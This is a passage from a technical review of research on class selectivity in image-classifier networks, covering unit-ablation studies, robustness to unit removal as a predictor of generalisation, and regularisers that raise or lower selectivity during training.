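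For all 200 networks, Morcos and colleagues summarised each removal curve by the area under it, which is roughly the network's average accuracy over the whole sequence of removals. A large area means low reliance on single directions. Networks with larger areas tended to have smaller generalisation errors, but the points fell into separate clusters instead of along a smooth line. They suggest that the clusters may reflect the particular solutions that training found, and they note that the relation also appeared within clusters. They varied the learning rate to get a wide spread of results, so the networks don't differ by chance alone, and the learning rate could have affected both robustness and generalisation. Even so, comparing these 200 networks is much better than comparing networks trained on shuffled labels with networks trained on true ones.

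### Predicting test accuracy without a test set

If the area under the curve tracks generalisation, a researcher could use it to choose between networks without setting images aside for testing. Morcos and colleagues tried this on 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images per training step). The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations and picked the one with the largest area. It had the highest test accuracy of the 48 in 13% of draws, was among the best five in 83% and was among the best ten in 98%. For a random pick, these figures would be about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was about 1% below the best available.

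That is impressive for a measure that uses no test images, but some of it may come from networks that trained badly. A removal curve starts at the network's training accuracy. If some settings left a network poorly trained, its curve could start low and its test accuracy would also be low, even without any special link to single directions. Morcos and colleagues don't compare the area with training accuracy as a predictor.

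Morcos and colleagues also tested the area as a signal for early stopping, which means ending training before a network fits its training images at the expense of accuracy on new ones. In a network trained on MNIST, the area began to fall when the training and test losses started to diverge. They also report a rank correlation of −0.728 between area and test loss over the course of training. The figure caption gives this number for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, but the surrounding text discusses only the MNIST network. The match in timing is more informative than the correlation, but it comes from a small network on an easy task. They call both tests proofs of principle and say that harder datasets need further work.

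### Dropout and batch normalisation

Morcos and colleagues expected dropout, which switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, to reduce reliance on single directions only up to a point. A memorising network can withstand dropout if each piece of information is copied to a few other units, and dropout creates no pressure for more copies than its rate requires. With three copies of everything, for example, removing 20% of the units at random removes all three copies of a given item less than 1% of the time, while removing 60% does so about 22% of the time.

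They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, using either true or shuffled labels. All of them kept nearly all their training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Past that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at every dropout rate. Dropout did discourage memorisation in another way, because networks with higher rates took longer to learn shuffled labels and learned them less well.

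Batch normalisation had a broader effect. Morcos and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with it and four without, and those with it were consistently and substantially more robust to the removal of units. This was also the only comparison between groups of networks in which they measured selectivity. A large fraction of feature maps had a high SI in the networks without batch normalisation, while the networks with it had substantially lower SI and higher mutual information. Network Dissection likewise found fewer concept detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalisation.

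Part of the fall in SI could come from how the index works. Adding a constant to a unit's activations lowers its SI, even though the next layer can cancel the constant, and batch normalisation resets this constant for every unit. The rise in mutual information suggests that something else changed too. But the networks without batch normalisation had dead feature maps, which carry no information, and these may account for some of the difference.

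### From reliance to selectivity

Morcos and colleagues have good evidence, at least on small datasets, that networks that rely less on single directions generalise better. In their abstract they also suggest that networks that generalise well reduce this reliance by making their units less selective. They base this suggestion on the batch normalisation result and a separate finding that selective units within a network are no more important than others. They don't plot a network's average SI against its test accuracy, either for the 200 networks or for the 192, where the comparison would have been most direct. In their discussion they write only that selective units may be harmful and that the question needs further work.

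Later papers state the link more strongly. Leavitt and Morcos write that the earlier work found a network's generalisation to be "negatively correlated (or uncorrelated)" with the selectivity of its units. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same words in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. Morcos co-wrote the earlier work and both later papers, so the stronger wording is not an outsider's misreading.

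Both papers also say that *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) replicated the finding. But Kanda and colleagues used two ready-made networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, and mainly compared the effects of deleting different units within each. They also deleted many units at once to vary the proportions of selective and non-selective units in a layer, and accuracy was highest when both kinds were present. Neither experiment compares separately trained networks, so neither shows that networks with less selective units generalise better. An early reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), gives a more accurate summary, that class selectivity poorly predicts a unit's importance to overall accuracy.

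The distinction matters partly because a network can be selective without relying much on single directions. For example, a network that tells ten classes apart could have 100 units in its last hidden layer, ten for each class, with each unit active only for its own class. Every unit would then have an SI of 1, the maximum. Yet if we removed half of the units at random, the chance that a given class would lose all ten of its units is less than one in a thousand, so accuracy would hardly fall.

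A network could instead number the classes from 0 to 9 and store the number in binary with four on/off units. Its average SI would be about 0.55. Losing the unit for the last binary digit would make 0 indistinguishable from 1, 2 from 3 and so on, which would cut accuracy to 50% at best. Losing any other unit would limit accuracy to 60% or 80%, depending on the unit. The less selective network is far more fragile because redundancy protects a network against the loss of units, and the SI doesn't measure it.

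Real networks are more complicated than either example, and selectivity and reliance may well be related in practice. The batch normalisation comparison is weak evidence that they are, because it has only two groups of networks. Anything batch normalisation changes will differ between the groups, whether or not one change causes another. Morcos and colleagues also report no test accuracies for these networks and rely instead on batch normalisation's general record of improving generalisation. Leavitt and Morcos later described batch normalisation and dropout as indirect ways of changing selectivity, which is partly why they built a regulariser that acts on it directly.

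The choice of measure matters here as well. Among the eight networks, the more robust ones had units that were less selective by the SI but more informative about the class by mutual information. Someone who had started with mutual information could have concluded that good generalisation goes with more informative units, which sounds almost like the opposite finding.

### Later tests across many networks

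Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test of the first half of the argument, the link between robustness and generalisation, in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed individual weights instead of whole units, so it isn't a strict re-test. For each of 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they set the smallest weights to zero until the training loss had risen by 10%. The fraction of weights left is the network's "prunability", and a small fraction means the network can do without most of its weights. They compared prunability with the generalisation gap, which is the test error minus the training error.

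Networks that could lose more weights had smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation of 0.65 on Kendall's τ. This measure is the share of pairs of networks that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the rankings agreed on about 82% of pairs. Kendall's τ is usually lower than Spearman's correlation on the same data, so the 0.65 isn't directly comparable with the Spearman correlation of 0.914. Removing weights at random gave a τ of 0.58.

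However, the correlation varies widely depending on which setting is changed. When Kuhn and colleagues compared networks that differed in only one setting, the correlation was 0.70 for the dropout rate but only 0.23 for depth and 0.16 for width. It was close to zero for weight decay, which penalises large weights, and for data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The average over the five settings was 0.22. Much of the overall correlation therefore seems to come from dropout. Since dropout trains a network to cope with missing parts, it could well improve both robustness to removal and generalisation without the first causing the second. After running a statistical test for a direct causal link, Kuhn and colleagues also considered one somewhat unlikely.

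Other predictors did at least as well. The training loss summed over the course of training, which is lower for networks that learn quickly, reached 0.71. A measure that takes more computation, based on how far the training images lie from the boundaries between classes, reached 0.81. These results don't contradict the 0.914 that Morcos and colleagues found, because they varied the learning rate and batch size, which are not among the five settings in Kuhn and colleagues' breakdown. But the results suggest that robustness to removal is a good predictor for some differences between networks and nearly useless for others.

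There is less evidence on selectivity itself, and some of it suggests the opposite. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that networks generalised better when their units were more selective for edge orientation. Orientation is a much simpler property than class, so a network could have filters that are highly selective for orientation and still have a low average SI.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, used nearly the same index as Morcos and colleagues, and did compare networks. They trained networks to recognise both an object's category and its viewing angle, but held back some combinations of the two from training. For example, a network might be trained on one car model seen only from the front and another seen only from the side, then tested on the first model seen from the side.

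Madan and colleagues argue that selectivity alone isn't enough for this. Suppose a unit responds to only one car model, with average activations of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 from five angles. Its selectivity index (SI) is 1, but it responds only weakly to the car from the last two angles. They therefore also score invariance, as 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest averages, and take the geometric mean of the two scores. For this unit, the invariance is 0.2 and the combined score is 0.45.

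Increasing the number of combinations covered by a fixed number of training images raised both the median combined score in the last convolutional layer and accuracy on held-out combinations. Using a separate network for each of the two tasks, instead of one shared network, also raised both. But accuracy on new images of familiar combinations fell somewhat as the training images became more varied, and on these images the shared networks did as well as the separate ones or slightly better.

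Units that are both selective and invariant were associated with better generalisation to unfamiliar combinations, but not with higher accuracy on the ordinary kind of test set that Morcos and colleagues used. Madan and colleagues changed the training data and the architecture rather than the units directly, so either change could have improved accuracy in some other way. The score combines selectivity and invariance, so it could rise because invariance increased while the SI stayed the same.

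## Does a network lose more when its selective filters are removed?

A network could depend heavily on its selective filters even if networks with more of them were no more accurate. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, give some reason to expect this. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) notes that such probes identify highly selective units as the most important. But a probe only shows which units carry class information in an easily readable form. The network's later layers may not use that information, and removing the units tests this directly.

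### One unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the loss on test images rose, and correlated that rise with the unit's SI. The usual loss for a single image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right class. The loss is close to 0 when $p$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. More selective units mattered very slightly more, but many highly selective ones had almost no effect when removed. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective feature map tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, selective feature maps were no more important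 than the rest.

The correlation of −0.428 could partly reflect depth. Later layers have higher SIs, and removing a unit from them does less damage, so pooling all the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity were unrelated to importance within every layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relation. Class detectors, if a network has any, are mostly in the later layers, where selectivity didn't predict importance. The evidence that selective units matter *less* comes mainly from the early layers, where few units are selective for a class.

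Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information. It was generally a poor predictor too, although there seemed to be some relation in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 networks.

Morcos and colleagues also compared the SI with a filter's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Research on shrinking networks by deleting filters has found that this norm predicts fairly well which filters a network can do without. Barrett and colleagues call it one of the best signals of importance, and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates how important the unit is. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that if the SI were also a good predictor, it should correlate with the norm. The two were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10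 network.

This is weaker evidence than the ablations, because two good predictors of the same thing can be uncorrelated with each other. If the SI and the norm each had a correlation of 0.7 with importance, their correlation with each other could still be zero, since $0.7^2 + 0.7^2$ is less than 1. The norm is also a questionable measure of importance in a network with batch normalisation, where doubling a filter's weights leaves its normalised output essentially unchanged.

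Kanda and colleagues got a more consistently negative result in AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper ImageNet classifier. They deleted each of the 4,096 units in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7, one at a time, and recorded the percentage change in loss. They measured selectivity with an index of the same form as the SI and with lifetime sparseness over single images.

| Layer | Correlation of class selectivity with rise in loss | Correlation of sparseness with rise in loss |
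|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet fc7 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

Kanda and colleagues found a similar negative correlation in every convolutional layer except the last one in each network and one early layer of VGG-19, although these units aren't filters. They calculated each correlation within a single layer, so differences between layers can't explain these correlations.

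Deleting selective units improves classification, as the paper's title says, but only for some units and by a tiny amount. In the paper's example, deleting a unit with a selectivity of 0.96 lowered the loss by 0.051%, and deleting one with a selectivity of 0.71 raised it by 0.293%. The median deletion in AlexNet's fc6 raised the loss slightly, by 0.053%. "Non-selective" is relative here, because the median selectivity in that layer was 0.90. The comparison is largely between very selective units and fairly selective ones, such as the unit at 0.71.

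Their choice of images raises further doubts. They kept only the five of 50 validation images per class that the network handled best, which excludes the difficult images where extra evidence might have decided the answer. Using five images per class also makes the index noisy. Under the assumptions that gave 0.17 for Tiny ImageNet, a unit whose activations were unrelated to class would score about 0.4.

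Kanda and colleagues then examined 597 units in AlexNet's fc6 that were more selective than the median and whose deletion lowered the overall loss. Deleting a unit raised the loss for its preferred category (by a median of $1.96 \times 10^{-4}$ on their scale) and lowered it for the other categories (by $1.38 \times 10^{-4}$). So these units did help with their own category, but they looked harmful overall because the overall loss also includes the 999 other categories.

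### Losses that an average hides

If only one class needs a unit, removing that unit can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points when there are 1,000 equally common classes, and by at most 10 points when there are ten. So with 1,000 classes, a unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by one point would look ten times as important as a unit whose removal lowers accuracy on one class from 100% to zero.

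Morcos and colleagues used test loss, which has no such ceiling but is still an average over all the images. If removing a unit cut the probability of the right class from 0.9 to 0.001 for every image of one class and changed nothing else, the loss on those images would rise by 6.8. The average loss would rise by 0.68 with ten classes, which would be hard to miss, but by only 0.007 with 1,000 classes. Averaging could therefore have hidden important selective units in their ImageNet network. It is a much less convincing explanation for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ten-class datasets for which they report the two correlations.

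In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how removing individual units affected accuracy on each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, each trained once on ImageNet and once on the 365 scene classes of the Places dataset. For every unit, they recorded the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop for any single class.

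Removing a unit that responded to beds from the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. In the three layers plotted, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, yet more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy for some class by more than 10 points when removed.

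The largest of 365 changes will look big partly by chance. Suppose removing a unit flipped 4% of the answers at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Overall accuracy would stay the same, but with 200 test images per class, as in Places, the worst-hit of the 365 classes would lose about 4 points. With 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the worst-hit class would lose about 9. So a 10-point fall in the worst-hit ImageNet class would prove little on its own.

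Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a control that addresses most of this worry. They rotated the layer's axes at random, as in the Network Dissection experiment, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. Removing a random direction is as likely as removing a single unit to hurt some class badly by chance, but it did less damage to the worst-hit class. The classes that lost the most accuracy when a unit was removed also matched what that unit responded to, which wouldn't happen by chance.

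Removing more selective units did less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call the SI a reasonably good predictor of damage to single classes. But in a review with Macke, Barrett and Morcos, who had both worked on the original study, put the size of the correlation at about 0.22 and describe it as significant but relatively weak. At that strength, selectivity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the rankings. The three also report that some highly selective units were critical for a class, while many were unimportant.

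The SI works better for predicting *which* class will lose the most accuracy when a unit is removed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the scene network from different starting weights and calculated each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, instead of keeping only the highest value. A simple classifier trained on the units of three copies correctly predicted the worst-affected class for 38% of the units in the other two, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Using correlations with the network's outputs or overlap with labelled concepts worked about equally well. A unit's selectivity across all classes is therefore a fair guide to its role in the network, even though its highest selectivity value does little to predict how much accuracy the network loses without it.

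Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, went from single units to small groups. They used a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 scenes and measured how well it told one class from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing scores 50%. For ski resorts, the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept only those 20 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, but accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%.

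The result for ski resorts was typical. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% for that class, whereas removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the ski-resort units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate images, so they weren't choosing units that happened to do well on the test set.

This is strong evidence that a class can depend on a few units, but weaker evidence about selective units, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by importance and didn't calculate an SI. Ski resorts are 1 of 365 equally common classes, so getting every ski resort wrong could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. It fell by 0.7 points, so the units must have mattered to other classes too. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes matched human concepts better than units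 important to one class or none. A good snow detector helps with every snowy scene, so, like a lamp detector, it can be important without being very selective for any one class.

Removing groups of units chosen for their selectivity can also hurt performance considerably. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports the effect of silencing face-selective units throughout a network. The more strongly an image category activated those units, the more its recognition suffered, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the change in performance. Silencing only the 1% most face-selective units in each layer gave a correlation of −0.54. Silencing face-selective units in only the first five layers sharply reduced the response to faces in the sixth, so the later face units seem to depend on the earlier ones.

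However, accuracy is not closely tied to how much a class depends on single units. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues added batch normalisation to the scene-trained AlexNet, accuracy stayed about the same, but removing a unit did less damage to the worst-hit class. They also trained a version with dropout that switched off half the feature maps in the last convolutional layer in each training batch. This greatly reduced both the damage from removing any one map and the number of concept detectors in the layer, and it lowered accuracy by 2 points. The layer before it became more sensitive to the loss of single units, as if part of the specialisation had moved there.

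### Units that cover for each other

If a network has 15 units that detect dogs and needs any eight of them, removing one has no effect, but removing all 15 might leave it unable to recognise dogs. This redundancy distorts the relation between selectivity and importance only if selective units have more substitutes than other units, which may well be true in later layers.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore removed units cumulatively, starting from either the most or the least selective. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which has ten classes of clothing pictures. They averaged the results over 50 networks with different starting weights (35 for CIFAR-10). The units in these networks aren't filters, so the results apply to convolutional networks only by analogy.

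They didn't use the SI but a related measure from information theory. If $T$ is a unit's output, sorted into "active" and "inactive", and $y$ is a class, the measure is

$$\max_y \sum_t P(t \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(t \mid y)}{P(t)}$$

The score is high if the unit behaves very differently for one class than it does overall. In the ten-class example, unit A, which is active only for beagles, scores 3.32 bits, and unit C, which is active for half of the classes, scores 1 bit. Unit B scores zero because it is slightly active for everything and so always counts as active. Sorting activity into finer levels would fix this, but Amjad and colleagues report that it made little difference to their ablation curves.

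Ranking all the units in a network together gave results resembling those of Morcos and colleagues. In MNIST networks, removing the units with the least mutual information did more harm than removing units at random: slightly more in networks trained with weight decay, and much more in those trained with dropout. Ranking and removing units one layer at a time mostly reversed the pattern. In networks with ReLUs, removing the most informative or selective units generally did the most harm. Exceptions included the second hidden layer of a FashionMNIST network, where removing the least selective units did more harm than removing random ones.

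Amjad and colleagues explain the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, where a relation that holds within each group changes direction once the groups are combined. For example, an early layer might have two units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, whose removal lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. A later layer might have two units with selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, whose removal lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, but across all four units the rank correlation between selectivity and lost accuracy is −0.6. In the real networks, units in the first hidden layer were less informative, but all later layers depended on them. Units in the second hidden layer were more informative, but many other units could substitute for them.

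This is a good reason to distrust any correlation that pools layers, including the −0.428. But it doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer of their convolutional networks and found a flat or negative relation. The studies used different networks, measures and methods of removal. Batch normalisation may be the most important difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks unless they stated otherwise, and Amjad and colleagues found that the positive relation was weak in networks trained with it. The relation was also weak in networks that used a smooth S-shaped function instead of a ReLU.

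Some of the positive relation also comes from inactive units. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 units appeared to be active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. Inactive units score zero on every measure and can't matter, so a layer with many of them will show a strong link between selectivity and importance even if selectivity makes no difference among the active units.

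The fourth hidden layer is a clearer example of redundancy. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the layer's 500 units to disable the network, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. They also describe the opposite problem, which no unit-by-unit score can detect. Suppose two classes are equally common and a network has two on/off units, with an image belonging to the first class if exactly one unit is on and to the second otherwise. Each unit alone is on for half of the images in both classes, so it carries no information about the class and has an SI of 0. Together the units identify the class perfectly, and removing either one reduces the network to guessing.

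Redundancy is one reason why Leavitt and Morcos later changed selectivity during training instead of removing selective units afterwards.

The type of selectivity also matters, especially in early layers. In Ukita's 2018 experiments, as Amjad and colleagues summarise them, removing filters selective for edge orientation from early layers harmed classification more than removing unselective ones did, while removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect. This is compatible with what Morcos and colleagues found in early layers, although it seems to be the reverse. A filter for vertical edges helps to recognise almost anything, so it can matter a lot despite a low SI. An early filter with a high SI may be useful for recognising fewer classes.

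### What zeroing does to a quiet unit

Setting a filter's output to zero changes nothing on images where it was already zero. A filter that was active for only one ImageNet class would output zero on 49,950 of the 50,000 validation images, so removing it could affect only the other 50. Removing a filter that is always active changes the layer's output for every image. Removing a typical unselective filter is therefore a much larger disturbance than removing a typical selective one.

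Part of that disturbance may be unrelated to the information a unit carries. Unit B's activation is 1.0 for beagles and 0.2 for everything else. Adding 1 to all its activations would lower its SI from 0.67 to 0.25 without changing its information. Setting the unit to zero would then remove at least 1.2 from the next layer's input on every image, instead of at least 0.2. The next layer would still subtract the constant it uses to cancel the extra 1, so its sums would be wrong for all ten classes. A steady background level thus lowers a unit's SI and increases the damage from zeroing it, which could produce some negative correlation between selectivity and importance even if all the units were equally informative.

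One remedy is to fix the unit at its average activation, which keeps the background and removes only the variation. If a unit has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, zeroing it changes its output by a mean square of $m^2 + s^2$, whereas fixing it at its mean changes it by only $s^2$. Despite this smaller change, fixing units at the mean did more damage than zeroing them in the CIFAR-10 networks, which is why Morcos and colleagues used zeroing throughout. Amjad and colleagues also used zeroing, but in a few cases their networks were slightly more robust when they fixed units at the mean.

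The result on CIFAR-10 may reflect the many units that are inactive on most images. Fixing such a unit at its mean gives the next layer a weak false signal on every image where the unit should be off, and these signals could add up when many units are fixed at once. Zeroing the unit keeps it off on those images, which can be informative, since an inactive dog detector is evidence that the image doesn't show a dog.

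Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods by removing more and more feature maps, not by relating each map's SI to the damage from removing it. Their comparison therefore shows which method does less damage overall, but not whether unselective units would still look more important than selective ones if each unit were held at its average activation.

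## Does forcing selectivity up or down change accuracy?

Ablation can only test a network that has already come to depend on its units. Leavitt and Morcos instead used a regulariser to change how selective the units became during training, then measured accuracy on new images. This tests much more directly whether selectivity affects accuracy, although the regulariser may change other things too.

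### A reward or penalty for selectivity

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which for a single image is the loss $-\ln p$ used in the ablation experiments. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted a multiple of the network's mean SI:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \ln \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_{u,l}$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, $L$ is the number of convolutional layers and $U_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$. The output layer is left out. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity, a negative $\alpha$ penalises it, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training.

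A network that guesses at random among Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes has a cross-entropy of $\ln 200$, or about 5.3. At $\alpha = -1$, lowering the mean SI from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, so the penalty is weak. At $\alpha = 5$, making every unit perfectly selective would reduce the loss by up to 5, almost as much as learning to classify every image correctly.

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a slightly modified VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of $\alpha$, they trained 20 networks from different random seeds. They kept each network's weights from the epoch (one pass through the training images) with the best validation accuracy, then tested the network on separate images. Ranadive and colleagues later switched the regulariser on at different epochs to test when selectivity matters.

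### Lowering selectivity

Reducing selectivity raised ResNet18's mean test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60% at $\alpha = -1$, and every setting from −0.1 to −2.5 gave a statistically significant gain. At $\alpha = -3$, accuracy returned to the level of ordinary training, although the mean SI was only about a third of its usual value. Once the mean SI fell below about 0.10, accuracy got steadily worse. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not improve, but their accuracy fell only slightly.

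| Network | Usual mean SI | Reduced mean SI | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 (2.5 times lower) | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 (20 times lower) | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 (5 times lower) | −0.5 points |
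| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.03 (10 times lower) | About −1 point |

Leavitt and Morcos write that ResNet20 learns more than three times the selectivity it needs for its best accuracy. That is slightly too strong, because they first detected a significant loss at a threefold reduction, but ResNet20 could lose more than half of its selectivity without losing accuracy. Another network became more accurate with less selectivity, while VGG16 lost a little accuracy even at the weakest penalty. These results are good evidence that most of the selectivity is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that it is harmful, which is what the paper's title suggests.

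The effect also depends on the layer. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet20's. The same penalty in the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best, and that gain had disappeared by $\alpha = -0.4$. It lowered ResNet20's accuracy. Class selectivity seems less useful, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones. This roughly matches the ablation results of Morcos and colleagues, where the early layers accounted for most of the negative relation between selectivity and importance.

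### Raising selectivity

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest $\alpha$ tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$, which is still 50 times better than guessing. ResNet20's accuracy fell faster and was down 5 points by $\alpha = 0.7$. Leavitt and Morcos thought rewarding selectivity in the last three layers might help, since the output layer next to them has to be class-selective anyway, but accuracy dropped immediately there too.

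Leavitt and Morcos considered two ways the reward could have damaged networks other than through selectivity itself. One is by creating dead units. If a weight update leaves a ReLU unit inactive for every training image, its gradient is zero and it can't recover, so the network has fewer working units. ResNet20 had more dead units at higher values of $\alpha$, but ResNet18 did not. They retrained ResNet20 with leaky ReLUs, which keep the gradient above zero. This eliminated the dead units but recovered very little of the lost accuracy.

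The other possibility is that units became silent for almost all images, which can give them a high SI without making them useful. In ResNet18, the share of units that were silent for at least half of the images exceeded 10% only at $\alpha = 10$ or more, far above the values at which accuracy first fell. In ResNet20 at $\alpha = 0.7$, most units still responded to more than 80% of the images. Silent units may contribute to the collapse at extreme values of $\alpha$, but they don't explain the losses at smaller values.

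A third possibility is that the networks needed longer to train. Without the regulariser, ResNet18 took about 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best test accuracy. With $\alpha$ between −2 and 1 it took up to 51 epochs, and outside that range it took more than 1.5 times as long as without the regulariser, or the time varied widely. All the ResNet18 networks trained for 90 epochs, with the same cuts to the learning rate at epochs 35, 50, 65 and 80. This fixed schedule could account for some of the accuracy lost at extreme values of $\alpha$, but it is a poor explanation for the losses at small positive values, where the networks had plenty of training time left.

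The SI reward also doesn't require units to prefer different classes, a weakness these controls don't address. If every unit in a layer responded only to beagles, the layer would have a mean SI of 1 but would be useless for telling the other classes apart. The cross-entropy works against this extreme, but a milder imbalance could still lower accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that this way of raising selectivity is harmful, but a method that also distributed units' preferences across all the classes might do better.

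### Where the class information goes

A network could lower the penalty by moving its class information from single units into combinations of units, as the rotation did when it turned dog and cat detectors into two mixed units. The network would then have off-axis selectivity, which is selectivity in a linear combination of units instead of in any one unit. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

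The first check used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums of one layer's units that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of another layer's units. The researchers converted the result into a distance, which is zero if one layer's activations are a rotated copy of the other's. Networks trained in the same way still differ somewhat, so the researchers first measured the distance between the two networks in each of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 networks at a given $\alpha$. They then compared each of those 20 networks with each of the 20 ordinary ones, which gave 400 pairs.

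The penalised networks were significantly further from the ordinary networks than from each other, except in ResNet18 at $\alpha = -0.1$, and the difference grew with the penalty. If the penalty only rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should be similar, so this result rules out a pure rotation. The penalty could still have rotated some of the class information while also changing the networks in other ways.

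In a second, more direct check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that made the new axes as selective as possible. They chose the rotation on validation images and measured the SI on test images. The highest selectivity they could find fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the class information had not all moved off-axis. But this highest selectivity was always above that of the single units, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly depended on the penalty. They call it an upper bound, but the search may have missed the best rotation, and combinations that aren't rotations could be more selective.

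The result for the last layers is unsurprising. The output layer calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the activations just before it, so an accurate network must have combinations of units there that are higher for one class than for the rest. The experiment therefore shows only that single units can be much less class-selective without much loss of accuracy, not that networks can do without class-selective combinations of units.

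Intervening on whole patterns of activation would test the broader claim. *The Sign Code* (2026) describes a regulariser designed for this. It reduces each image's activations to a code of signs, which for ReLU units roughly records which units are on, and compares two codes by counting the units on which they differ. In a network with strong class structure, the images with the most similar codes belong to the same class. The regulariser breaks up these groups by penalising overlap between the codes of images from the same class. This tests whether generalisation depends on class structure across many units at once. It isn't a replication of Leavitt and Morcos, because it doesn't act on the SI.

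### A loophole in the index

A network can also lower its SI by adding a constant to its units' activations. This loses no information because later layers can cancel the constant. The networks in these experiments use batch normalisation, whose learned offsets make this easy.

At an SI of 0.01, a unit's average activation for its best class is only about 2% higher than its average for the other classes. ResNet20 had lost only 2 points of accuracy at roughly this SI, so it must have been using small differences between much larger activations, patterns across many units, or both.

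Leavitt and Morcos have some evidence that the background isn't the whole explanation. Precision fell in both ResNets when they penalised the SI, and adding a constant to a unit's activations can't change its precision, because the ranking of the images stays the same. The search for the most selective rotation also supports this, because it subtracts each axis's lowest value before calculating the SI, which removes any constant background. The units probably did become less class-specific, but by less than the drop in SI suggests.

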